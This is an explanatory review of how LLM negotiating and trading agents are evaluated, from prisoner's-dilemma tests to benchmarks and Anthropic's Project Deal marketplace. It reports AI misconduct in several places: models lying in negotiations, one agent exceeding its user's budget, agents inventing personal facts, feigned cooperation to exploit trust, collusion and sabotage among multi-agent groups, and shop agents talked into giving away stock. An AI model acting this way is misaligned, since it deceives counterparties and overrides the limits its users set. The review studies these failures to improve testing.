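Han and colleagues' significance tests rule out chance as the sole cause of the spread in each of the five models. Most of the change occurs where the penalties are small fractions, and the models share no pattern from ordinary numbers upwards. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written. A tester who states the supplier's losses as 0.05 million euros might get a different cooperation rate from one who writes 50,000 euros.

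Each model's sensitivity to scale also varied by a factor of about two across prompt languages. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then asked the model to maximize its reward, so this comparison does not separate the effect of language from the effect of a confusing instruction.

### The same game in another story

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of framing, but for models that are long out of date. The researchers took cooperation rates from the charts in an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari, which set the same games in different stories, and ran no models themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated when the players were chief executives at a business meeting, but cooperated 98.7% of the time when they were friends looking for a compromise. LLaMa-2 went from 3% to 91%.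 GPT-3.5 changed much less, but the researchers rightly warn against counting this stability as skill, since a model that ignored the game altogether would be perfectly stable.

The two stories may not pose the same problem. The points are identical, but a reader could reasonably take "friends" as information about what the players care about. People also cooperate more when an experimenter gives the same dilemma a communal name rather than a commercial one.

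Wording still matters in tests of newer models. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When explicit payoffs were added to a realistic story, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often in two games, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. With only payoffs and no story, they chose it in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. These average shifts are far smaller than GPT-4's, but the comparison is loose because the prompts were changed in a different way.

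Kundu and colleagues found larger effects in single rounds. They gave each model a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. Six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. One argument for this pattern assumes that the other agent makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects. Under the valve payoffs, cooperating then yields 2b on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when b exceeds one half. Philosophers dispute whether a player should reason this way, since choosing to cooperate does not cause the other agent to cooperate.

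The argument doesn't cover everything the models did, however. Some cooperated significantly less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and a Qwen model sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. A remark that both companies use similar software might change a selling agent's conduct more than a change in price would.

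### Disposition, instruction or familiarity

A cooperation rate averages over opponents, which alone can make it misleading. In a ten-round game, the same tit-for-tat policy cooperates 100% of the time with an unconditional cooperator and 10% of the time with an unconditional defector. Similarly, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* that the open model Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round with a copy of itself, but play collapsed into mutual defection when its partner was the smaller Llama-3-8B.

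How often a model cooperates after each of its opponent's moves comes closer to describing a disposition than its overall cooperation rate does. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, calculated these conditional rates for 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent cooperated and 4.5% after the opponent defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in either case. Overall cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

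The last round is particularly revealing because nobody can punish a defection there. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly 100% of first rounds and 57% of last rounds, and Affonso interprets the latter as cooperation for its own sake. The model may have become less cooperative over time, or it may have kept cooperating with opponents that cooperated and punished those that defected. Affonso tested the nine frontier models only against fixed programs, some of which always defect, and ran one trial per combination, so the 57% alone does not show which explanation is correct.

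Cooperation rates can also measure the effect of instructions. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 68% of situations when the prompt specified a collective attitude and in 8% when it specified a selfish one. The attitude affected cooperation more than the choice among the three models did. If the supplier can change cooperation this much with one word, a certificate would have to specify the instructions it covers.

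But the same kind of instruction can have the opposite effect. Han and colleagues added the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" to their prompts. At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more under the selfish line. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini reversed this at larger scales, while Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish line at every scale. Han and colleagues don't know why. The models may have taken "cooperative" to mean confessing, since the story in the prompts is a police interrogation, but this would not explain why the effect depends on the scale.

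Familiarity with a famous game is the hardest of the three to exclude. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested for it by changing the wording and keeping the payoffs. Three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in 100% of rounds when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but in only 52%, 36% and 47% of rounds when they were called "Circle" and "Square". In six newly generated dilemmas with these neutral labels, the same models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The smaller Llama-3-8B showed the opposite pattern, cooperating 2% of the time when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and about half the time when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task.

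These models are from 2024, and newer ones do not seem to depend on the words alone. Tewolde and colleagues hid the labels and found defection, while Affonso used random letters and found a lot of cooperation. But a model could still recognize the game in Affonso's standard version, because it keeps the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from Axelrod's original tournaments.

Reading the agent's reasoning might help to separate these explanations. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *M3-BENCH* that an agent may cooperate for several rounds in order to exploit the trust this builds, and that anyone measuring only its cooperation rate would mistake this for goodwill. They therefore also score each agent's stated reasons and messages across 24 games. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 does the scoring, but it is also one of the 11 models evaluated, so its scores for itself need an independent check.

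### The case for standard games

Researchers could detect most of these faults only because the games are so simple. Han and colleagues could call Grok's change of 64 percentage points an error because theory predicts a change of exactly zero. In a free-form negotiation over valve housings, nobody could calculate what the agent should have done, and the same instability might be mistaken for sensitivity to circumstances. Control over incentives also supports the main result of CoopEval, the rise from 0.07 to 0.80 under contracts. The models, instructions and base games stayed the same while the mechanism changed, so this result is much better established than any single model's cooperation rate. It gives some support to relying on mechanisms instead of dispositions.

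Standard games also let testers compare agents. Affonso proposes running the same set on every new version of a model to detect changes in behavior. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%, a change that a company upgrading its purchasing agent would want to know about. Such comparisons need care because the models may also differ in size. Affonso reports a 33-fold fall in cooperation within OpenAI's models, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with the very small GPT-5 Nano. The larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

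Results are not comparable across experiments that use different prompts. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 100% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it answered without explicit reasoning, however much history it saw. In Affonso's experiments, the same model cooperated 14% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22% after its opponent defected. Either result alone would give a reader a firm but probably wrong idea of how the model behaves.

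*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) therefore asks researchers to vary such details deliberately, and itself varies the format of the persona, the wording of the instructions and the way the prompt presents past rounds. A tester following this advice would run each game in many equivalent versions and report the whole range. For Grok 4.20 in this game, "between 27% and 91%, depending on the units" is a more accurate description than any single figure. Even a narrow range would apply only to choices between a few labeled options. Affonso notes that nobody has yet shown that such results carry over to negotiation in natural language, the kind of setting that the Concordia contest of 2024 began to test.

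## Negotiation benchmarks and unfamiliar partners

Negotiation benchmarks are closer to the purchasing agent's situation than the standard games are, because two agents exchange free text until they agree on terms or give up. Unlike the standard games, however, they have no known right answer. A tester who assigns both reservation prices can compute how the agents split the surplus, but the split depends on both agents' behavior.

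Contracts with several terms are harder to score. Suppose delivery a week earlier costs the supplier €1 per housing and saves the manufacturer €3. Adding early delivery to the contract raises the surplus from €10 to €12, so both sides can gain. Negotiation researchers call increasing the surplus "creating value" and dividing it "claiming value". An agent can be good at one and bad at the other.

Before language models, researchers avoided part of the difficulty by leaving out language. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition had agents bargain over several issues under predefined scoring rules. Agents that negotiate in free text can also persuade, threaten and lie.

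### Business-school cases in PieArena

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts cases from the negotiation courses of an American business school. Each case gives both parties a private scoring rule and a private payoff from walking away. The parties exchange messages for up to six rounds, and a formula converts the final contract into a payoff for each. The researchers started with 326 models and kept 13. One screening test was a property sale in which no price suited both sides, and a model had to walk away reliably to stay in.

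Each of the 13 models first negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself. The score was the pair's total surplus as a share of the maximum possible. GPT-5 averaged 96.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80.0%, compared with 87.4% for pairs of business students on the same case. Negotiating with a copy measures how well a model creates value but not how hard it bargains, because one copy's gain beyond an even split is the other's loss and the model's average share is always one half.

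To measure hard bargaining, Zhu and colleagues used cross-play, which tests an agent against agents built on other models. Each model met every other model in both roles of three cases: a job offer, a patent license and a contractor's price quote. The researchers then estimated one skill number θ for each model. In their ranking model, the share of the surplus that model A can expect against model B is

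share of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = θ_A − θ_B + role effect ± speaking effect.

The role effect corrects for cases that favor one side, and the speaking effect corrects for who writes first. These corrections are large in the price quote, where the estimated role effect was 0.470 and the effect of speaking first was −0.109. Between two equally skilled models, the one in the favored role can therefore expect 59% of the surplus if it speaks first and 64% if it speaks second. A tester who ran the selling agent only in the favored role would mistake this advantage for skill.

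Giving each model a single number also implies a strict order. If A is more skilled than B, and B more than C, then A must do better than C by a predictable amount. The formula cannot represent a trick that works on only one opponent, so the trick's effect becomes part of the error. On negotiations held out from fitting, the predicted share was off by an average of 13.8 percentage points. That error includes both chance and effects specific to a pairing.

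GPT-5 also negotiated with students who had just completed the course. In a property sale where only the price was open, it took 60.3% of the surplus, but it was always the buyer, so its role could explain some or all of the gap. Part of the advantage is probably real, because GPT-5 also led the price-quote ranking against other models after the researchers corrected for role. In a hiring case with randomly assigned roles, the students took 53.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

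Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) relays a university roundup that describes a Yale analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Several of PieArena's researchers work at Yale, but PieArena has 13 models and more than 25,000 transcripts, so the two may be separate studies or different versions of one. The article names neither the five models nor the winner, so it adds no evidence about any agent's conduct.

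### Lies, arithmetic and valid contracts

Zhu and colleagues also measured several kinds of behavior separately from the payoffs, and these measurements are more useful for a certificate than the ranking. A language model judged the transcripts for lies without knowing which models were negotiating, and the researchers checked its judgments against other models and human annotators. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents did slightly better, taking about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus for each standard deviation increase in the gap between their lie rates.

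The lie rate also depended heavily on the case. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in cases with several issues and 46.8% when only the price was open. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 23.3% and 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in pure price bargaining, most persuasion consists of claims nobody can check, such as those about costs, urgency and outside quotes. The invented rival bid in the valve example is one such claim. A tester who certified o4-mini-high as mostly honest after multi-issue cases would have badly underestimated how likely it was to lie in a sale of valve housings on price alone.

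Computation was closer to all-or-nothing. GPT-5.2 calculated its payoffs correctly every time, and GPT-4.1 only 5.4% of the time. The models ranked differently again on instruction compliance. Claude Opus 4.5 gave its final contract in the required format in only 68.3% of negotiations. It often failed because it added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer. A conformance test would fail this agent for a fault unrelated to how it bargains.

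These scores all measure a model together with its scaffold. The researchers added one module that tracked what the other side seemed to want and another that planned each round. With these modules, Claude Opus 4.5's score against copies of itself rose from 80.0% to 90.3% of the possible surplus, and ERNIE 4.5 moved from twelfth to seventh in the multi-issue ranking. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's computation accuracy in the multi-issue cases fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, possibly because the modules made its prompts longer.

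### A simulated buyer with known secrets

When two language models negotiate, either may have caused a bad result. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity with TERMS-Bench, which replaces the opponent with a simulator. At the start of each negotiation, the simulator draws a reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The tester knows all three, which are hidden from the agent.

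The simulator then follows fixed rules with some randomness. It never accepts a price worse than its reservation price. Otherwise, it becomes more likely to accept as the offer improves and the deadline approaches, and it accepts more readily when playing an urgent counterpart. When it makes a new offer, it concedes a fraction of the distance left to its reservation price. For example, if a simulated buyer has a limit of €50, last offered €42 and now concedes a quarter of the distance, it offers €44, give or take some noise. GPT-5.2 puts the simulator's moves into words but does not influence them.

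Each of the 13 agents played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of them, no price suited both sides. The table gives six of the agents and a simple program that concedes 30% of its remaining distance with every offer:

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus | Error about the opponent | Negotiations with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
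| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 0.228 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.601 | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.247 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0.251 | 0% |
| Fixed 30% concession | 99.9% | 0.387 | – | 0% |

The share of surplus counts a missed deal as zero. The error about the opponent combines the agent's mistakes about the opponent's reservation price, urgency and stance. Serious violations include invalid actions and offers beyond the agent's own reservation price.

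Deal rates barely distinguish recent agents, and the simple program closes as many deals as any of them. Different agents lead on the other measures. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its opponent but only an average share. GLM-5.1 did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on surplus but broke a rule in more than 1% of negotiations.

Better information about the opponent did not help much either. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents the exact probabilities of the simulator's hidden traits, based on everything it had done so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible policy against the simulator. All 13 agents took a smaller share when the simulator's wording gave useful hints about its stance than when it did not, although for four of them the difference could be chance. The researchers attribute this to agents conceding too much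 to a warm tone and reacting badly to pressure. The tone of the purchasing agent's messages might therefore affect the price it pays.

### Two sellers with the same deal rate

Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had deal rates of 99.3% and 99.9%, a difference that chance could explain. When they closed a deal, their average shares of the surplus were 0.699 and 0.523. If each took its average share when selling valve housings for a supplier with a limit of €40 to a buyer with a limit of €50, Claude would sell at €46.99 and Doubao at €45.23.

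| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Deals in 1,000 attempts | 993 | 999 |
| Price per housing | €46.99 | €45.23 |
| Supplier's gain on 10,000 housings | €69,900 | €52,300 |
| Manufacturer's gain on 10,000 housings | €30,100 | €47,700 |

The supplier would choose Claude Opus 4.6, since the six extra failures in 1,000 attempts cost it far less than the higher price brings in. The manufacturer would rather buy from Doubao, whose average is close to an even split. A ranking by surplus therefore orders agents by how well they serve their own users, and the counterparty might prefer the reverse order.

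Even so, the manufacturer shouldn't take Doubao's score as evidence of fairness. An agent can get about half the surplus because it aims for an even split, or because it tries for more but gives in too early. Zhang and colleagues describe Doubao as quick to compromise. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by varying how fast the simulated buyer concedes. An agent that aims for an even split should refuse a larger share when the buyer concedes very quickly, provided it can tell that the buyer is giving away too much.

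### How knowledge of the other side's limit changes the deal

TERMS-Bench keeps both reservation prices private, as they are in most real trade. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the market's designer reveals some of this information. Each of ten models played against copies of itself, always with instructions to maximize its own gain. In the bargaining game, the buyer and seller each knew only their own reservation price, that price plus whether a deal was possible, or both exact reservation prices.

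The score in this game rewards agreement and balance. For a price p between the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v, it is

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)².

With the valve limits, €45 scores 1 and €49 scores 0.36, and failing to agree scores 0. Erdogan and colleagues report the following averages for negotiations of up to six messages:

| Model | Knows only that a deal is possible | Knows both limits |
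|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

If every negotiation had ended in a deal with the same split, 0.71 would correspond to about 77:23 and 0.17 to about 96:4. The same disclosure made GPT-6 Sol's deals better and Grok 4.7's much worse. The best offers that Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 agents made were more balanced under full disclosure, yet the agents settled on less balanced ones or reached no deal.

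Full disclosure also reduced the total gains in some markets. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each agent submitted one price and could not revise it. Suppose a buyer values a housing at €50, the seller's cost is €40, and each knows the other's figure. If the buyer bids €42 and the seller asks €48, they don't trade and the whole €10 gain is lost. With full information, Claude Opus 5.5 realized 64.1% of the possible gains, compared with 94.6% when agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

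In a third game, agents swapped two kinds of goods that they valued differently. Claude Sonnet 5's gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum when its agents saw exact valuations instead of a ranking. GPT-6 Sol's fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, and its agents made more counteroffers that increased their own gain while shrinking the total. No level of disclosure was best for every model, so testers should report what each side knew. In practice, a purchasing agent may reveal its limit by accident, or a seller may guess it from past prices that a marketplace publishes.

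### Training against one seller

Training can also completely change how an agent bargains. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer built on an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The buyer always faced a seller built on the same model, and the software prevented the seller from selling below cost. They used 802 products from an Amazon price history for training and kept 128 for testing.

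The training reward was the buyer's share of the surplus. With the valve limits, a purchase at €42 would earn 0.8. A negotiation without a deal earned 0. An offer above the buyer's budget earned −1, as did any purchase when the seller's cost exceeded that budget. The buyer learned from the second penalty to walk away from impossible deals.

Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. During the first 12 training rounds it learned to open far lower and got better prices. Between rounds 12 and 20 its opening offers became so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. By round 60 its results had recovered, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion. The trained buyer took more of the surplus than models over ten times its size.

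Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer's bargaining skill transferred to stronger sellers it had never met and to sellers instructed to be hostile. This is useful to a company that wants a capable purchasing agent, and it suggests that the training did more than exploit one seller's weaknesses. But the new sellers were still bargaining over price in the same way, so the result is little evidence about contracts with several terms or long relationships. The reward also has no term for honesty. If a made-up competing quote lowers the price, training reinforces it as much as a true one, so the persuasion that transfers to new sellers may include lying. A tester would therefore have to repeat any test for lies after such training.

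### Partners nobody has seen before

In all the studies so far, the testers knew the opponents when they designed the test. Two competitions instead let different teams build the agents.

MIT Sloan describes a tournament in which entrants from more than 40 countries designed negotiating agents that played over 180,000 negotiations. Ruthless agents did not win, though many entrants had assumed they would. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) treats warmth and dominance as separate traits, so an agent can be friendly and assertive at once. The failure of ruthlessness is evidence only about this field of entrants, and it might do better among agents that all give in to pressure.

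The Concordia contest, which ran at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, was designed specifically to test generalization. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, explain how it worked. Entrants submitted only the scaffold, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger language model. They could first try their agents on public scenarios in five settings:

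- friends choosing a pub
- haggling over a price
- founding a state
- workers deciding on collective action
- a reality show

The organizers then scored the agents on scenarios and with background players that were new to the entrants. Finally, the five best agents played one another to determine the winner.

Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, most players were copies of the entrant's agent and a few were background players. This tested whether cooperation among the copies survived a few players with other habits. In visitor mode, a single copy joined a group of background players and had to recognize and follow their customs. The supplier's selling agent would be a visitor when it entered an established marketplace, and a resident if most sellers came to use it. A good score in one mode does not imply a good score in the other.

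Smith and colleagues found that some agents did moderately well in negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. They conclude that the agents fell well short of what reliable cooperation with strangers would require. The contest's models are now at least two years old, so these results are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The method of testing agents on held-out scenarios and with held-out partners remains much more useful than the results.

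The contest also doesn't show whether an agent would exploit a gullible partner, which matters to the manufacturer. The organizers chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its own goals only by finding gains for both sides, so a purely selfish agent with enough skill should act just like a cooperative one. Such a contest can show whether an agent is able to cooperate with strangers. To learn whether it would exploit them, the tester would need held-out partners that an agent could profitably exploit.

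### What belongs to the agent and what to the pairing

Some parts of a negotiation score depend mostly on the agent. Whatever the opponent does, a tester can check the agent's arithmetic, output format and respect for the user's limits against the agent's instructions. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that had a budget of $500 for an iPhone and agreed to pay $900. The opponent may have tempted the agent into this, but the error is still the agent's. The lie rate also measures the agent's conduct, but a tester has to report it separately for each kind of case.

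The share of the surplus has three components: the agent's average result, how generous the opponent is on average, and an effect that appears only when these two meet. The invented shares below separate them:

| | Against a tough buyer | Against a soft buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 45% | 75% | 60% |
| Seller B | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Average | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The two sellers have the same average. On average, they get 10 points less from the tough buyer and 10 points more from the soft one. The remaining 5 points in each cell come from the specific pairing, since Seller A does worse than expected against the tough buyer and better than expected against the soft one. A certificate that listed only the average would show no difference between the sellers, even though the soft buyer pays Seller A much more than Seller B.

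Published results suggest that the agent's own component is substantial. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues sorted the agents into five bargaining styles, and no agent changed its style across six types of simulated opponent. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which 18 models bargained with simulated suppliers, reports a spread of 0.204 between models and 0.051 between six types of supplier. But a model's rank could move by as many as thirteen places depending on the supplier. The spread between suppliers can be small despite these changes in rank because it is calculated after averaging over all models, which cancels the pairing effects, as the averages in the table do.

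The opponents in both benchmarks are also variations on a single simulator, and real agents from other developers probably differ more. Testing against real agents takes a lot of work, because a marketplace with 100 agents has 4,950 pairs and a newcomer adds another 100. If the marketplace tests the newcomer against only some of the others, it can estimate the newcomer's average result but has to assume that the untested pairings would go much like the tested ones.

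## Markets in which agents traded real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which people received the goods their agents bought, unlike the negotiation benchmarks, in which testers invent the goods. For one week in December 2025, 69 employees at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic ran the market four times with different mixes of models, so the experiment also gives an estimate of how much a price depends on the model behind each agent.

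### One market in four versions

Each participant spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic wrote the agent's instructions from these answers. Each agent had $100 to spend. Its user later received that amount as a gift card, plus the value of what the agent had sold and minus the value of what it had bought. The software gave the agents turns at random in a Slack channel, where they could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents wrote in ordinary language, without a fixed protocol, and never checked with their users.

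In one exchange, a seller's agent asked for about $75 for an old folding bike. The buyer's agent pointed to the repairs the bike needed and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they settled on $65.

| Run | Models | Participants could watch | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
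| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | All Claude Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most advanced model at the time and Haiku 4.5 its smallest. In Runs B and C, every participant had an even chance of getting either model. Participants found out which run was real only after filling in a survey. In the real run, the agents listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

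All the evidence on the difference between the models therefore comes from runs whose deals nobody carried out. This probably matters little, since all four runs used the same interviews and the participants didn't know which run would count.

### The same item sold by different models

Average prices alone would not show what the model contributes, because Opus might simply have had better things to sell. Random assignment makes a large imbalance of this kind unlikely, and comparing each item with itself across runs removes it. Anthropic fitted an equation of this form to all 782 deals in the four runs:

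price = level for this item + level for this run + a (if the seller has Opus) + b (if the buyer has Opus) + chance

The first term accounts for everything about an item that stays the same, such as its quality and how much people want it. This leaves the difference in price when another model sells or buys the same item. Only the 161 items that sold at least twice can contribute to this comparison. Runs A and D provide no information about Haiku, but they make the estimates of the item levels more precise.

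The result was a = $2.68 and b = −$2.45, so Opus earned more as a seller and paid less as a buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12 and the mean of about $20, but they are fairly uncertain. The reported p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for the seller's gain and $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer's saving.

For an item that would cost $20 between two Haiku agents, the equation predicts these prices:

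| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku sells** | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| **Opus sells** | $22.68 | $20.23 |

If both sides switch to the stronger model, the price moves by only 23 cents. Almost all of the price advantage comes from negotiating against a weaker model. The manufacturer in the valve example could therefore pay more after the supplier upgrades its selling agent, even though the manufacturer's purchasing agent hasn't changed.

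The equation adds the two effects, so it leaves out any effect specific to a particular pairing of seller and buyer. Such an effect may exist, since Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55 where the equation predicts $2.45. But these averages are unadjusted and cover different items, so they can't establish a pairing effect.

A simpler comparison uses the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Some of the gap therefore arose before any haggling, when each model set an opening price based on the same interview. Anthropic also cautions that the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers,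 the estimates may overstate its negotiating skill.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Most of the extra deals were probably purchases, because an item was only 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus. Participants listed about eight items each, so that comes to about half an extra sale per person. Anthropic counts the extra deals in Opus's favor, but a purchase isn't always a gain. For example, one agent in the real run bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

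### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked for a friendly agent, while others wanted one that would open low and negotiate hard. Claude read all the interviews and marked which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. Adjusting for asking price reduced the difference to about $1, which was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

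Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but its evidence on the instructions is weaker than its evidence on the models. Participants chose their own instructions, which stayed the same in all four runs, so the analysis has to compare different people. For buyers, the reported p-value is compatible with anything from a saving of more than $3 to an extra cost of more than $4, a range that includes effects as large as the model's. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

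It is unlikely that this result came from agents ignoring their instructions. When one participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent talked that way in every listing and negotiation that Anthropic quotes. It seems an agent can adopt a tone without getting a different price.

The re-runs of Project Swap, the later book market, provide a better test because Anthropic set the instructions itself. It repeated every trading floor dozens of times, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. But in the social dilemmas that Willis and colleagues studied, changing one word about the agent's attitude affected cooperation more than changing the model did. Instructions that barely affected prices might still change whether an agent keeps its side of a long-term arrangement, so a tester can't assume they are harmless.

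### What the participants noticed

After trading, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Opus users were about 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals on another seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The average fairness scores may hide one-sided deals. If low scores mean that a deal favored the buyer and high scores that it favored the seller, a model that tilted every deal its own way might score 5 when it sold and 3 when it bought, for an average of 4. A model that lost out in every deal might have the reverse scores and the same average.

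Participants also ranked the four runs by what their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. With 28 people, the split would have had to be at least 20 to 8 to be statistically significant, so participants may well have had a modest preference for Opus that the comparison could not confirm. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* therefore slightly overstates the result when it reports that people with weaker agents had no idea they were losing out.

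Even so, the survey gives strong reason not to use satisfaction to check outcomes. Representation by Haiku cost a participant roughly $15 over the week, at about $2.50 per deal and between five and six deals per person. The ratings did not reliably reflect this loss, even though participants could see the results of all four runs. An ordinary user sees only one result, so someone who gets $38 for a folding bike has no reason to complain unless they learn that another model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. A marketplace that relies on complaints would miss such losses, but it could find them by comparing similar items across models, as Anthropic did.

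### Books and a five-minute chat

In Project Swap, employees in six Anthropic offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could measure outcomes by comparing the agent's ranking with its user's instead of relying on satisfaction afterwards.

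The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books form 45 pairs, so the agent ordered about 27 of them correctly, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent could still easily bargain well for the wrong book. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

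This complicates any test that uses final outcomes. A purchasing agent might accept a late delivery because it concedes too easily, or because nobody told it that the production line would stop. The final contract looks the same in both cases. A tester who assigns the agent's goals, as in a benchmark, can tell them apart, but a marketplace operator who has only the real contracts usually can't.

### Colleagues without a reason to cheat

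The participants in Project Deal were volunteers who worked together and traded with money from their employer. One told Claude that it was important to seem nice, because the buyers would be coworkers. Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive or adversarial, and the agents negotiated accordingly. One buyer's agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned in the same message that its user had allowed it to spend anything under $5. A profit-maximizing seller's agent would have asked for $4.99, but this one expressed delight that the balls were going to "a fellow Claude".

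That remark points to a problem with using only one developer's models. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected against an agent described as completely different from themselves and cooperated with one described as identical. If Claude agents treat one another more leniently, a market made up only of Claude agents is weak evidence of how they would treat agents built on other models. Sharing a model doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents.

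Some agents also invented facts when they had little to gain. One agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog said it had replied late because it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. Anyone designing a test for lies would have to decide whether to count this statement, because it is false but hardly a bargaining tactic.

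Shop agents have done much worse with customers who try to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees goaded a Claude agent running a small office shop into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked another shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The customers in both cases were people, but a rival company could build an agent to try the same thing thousands of times.

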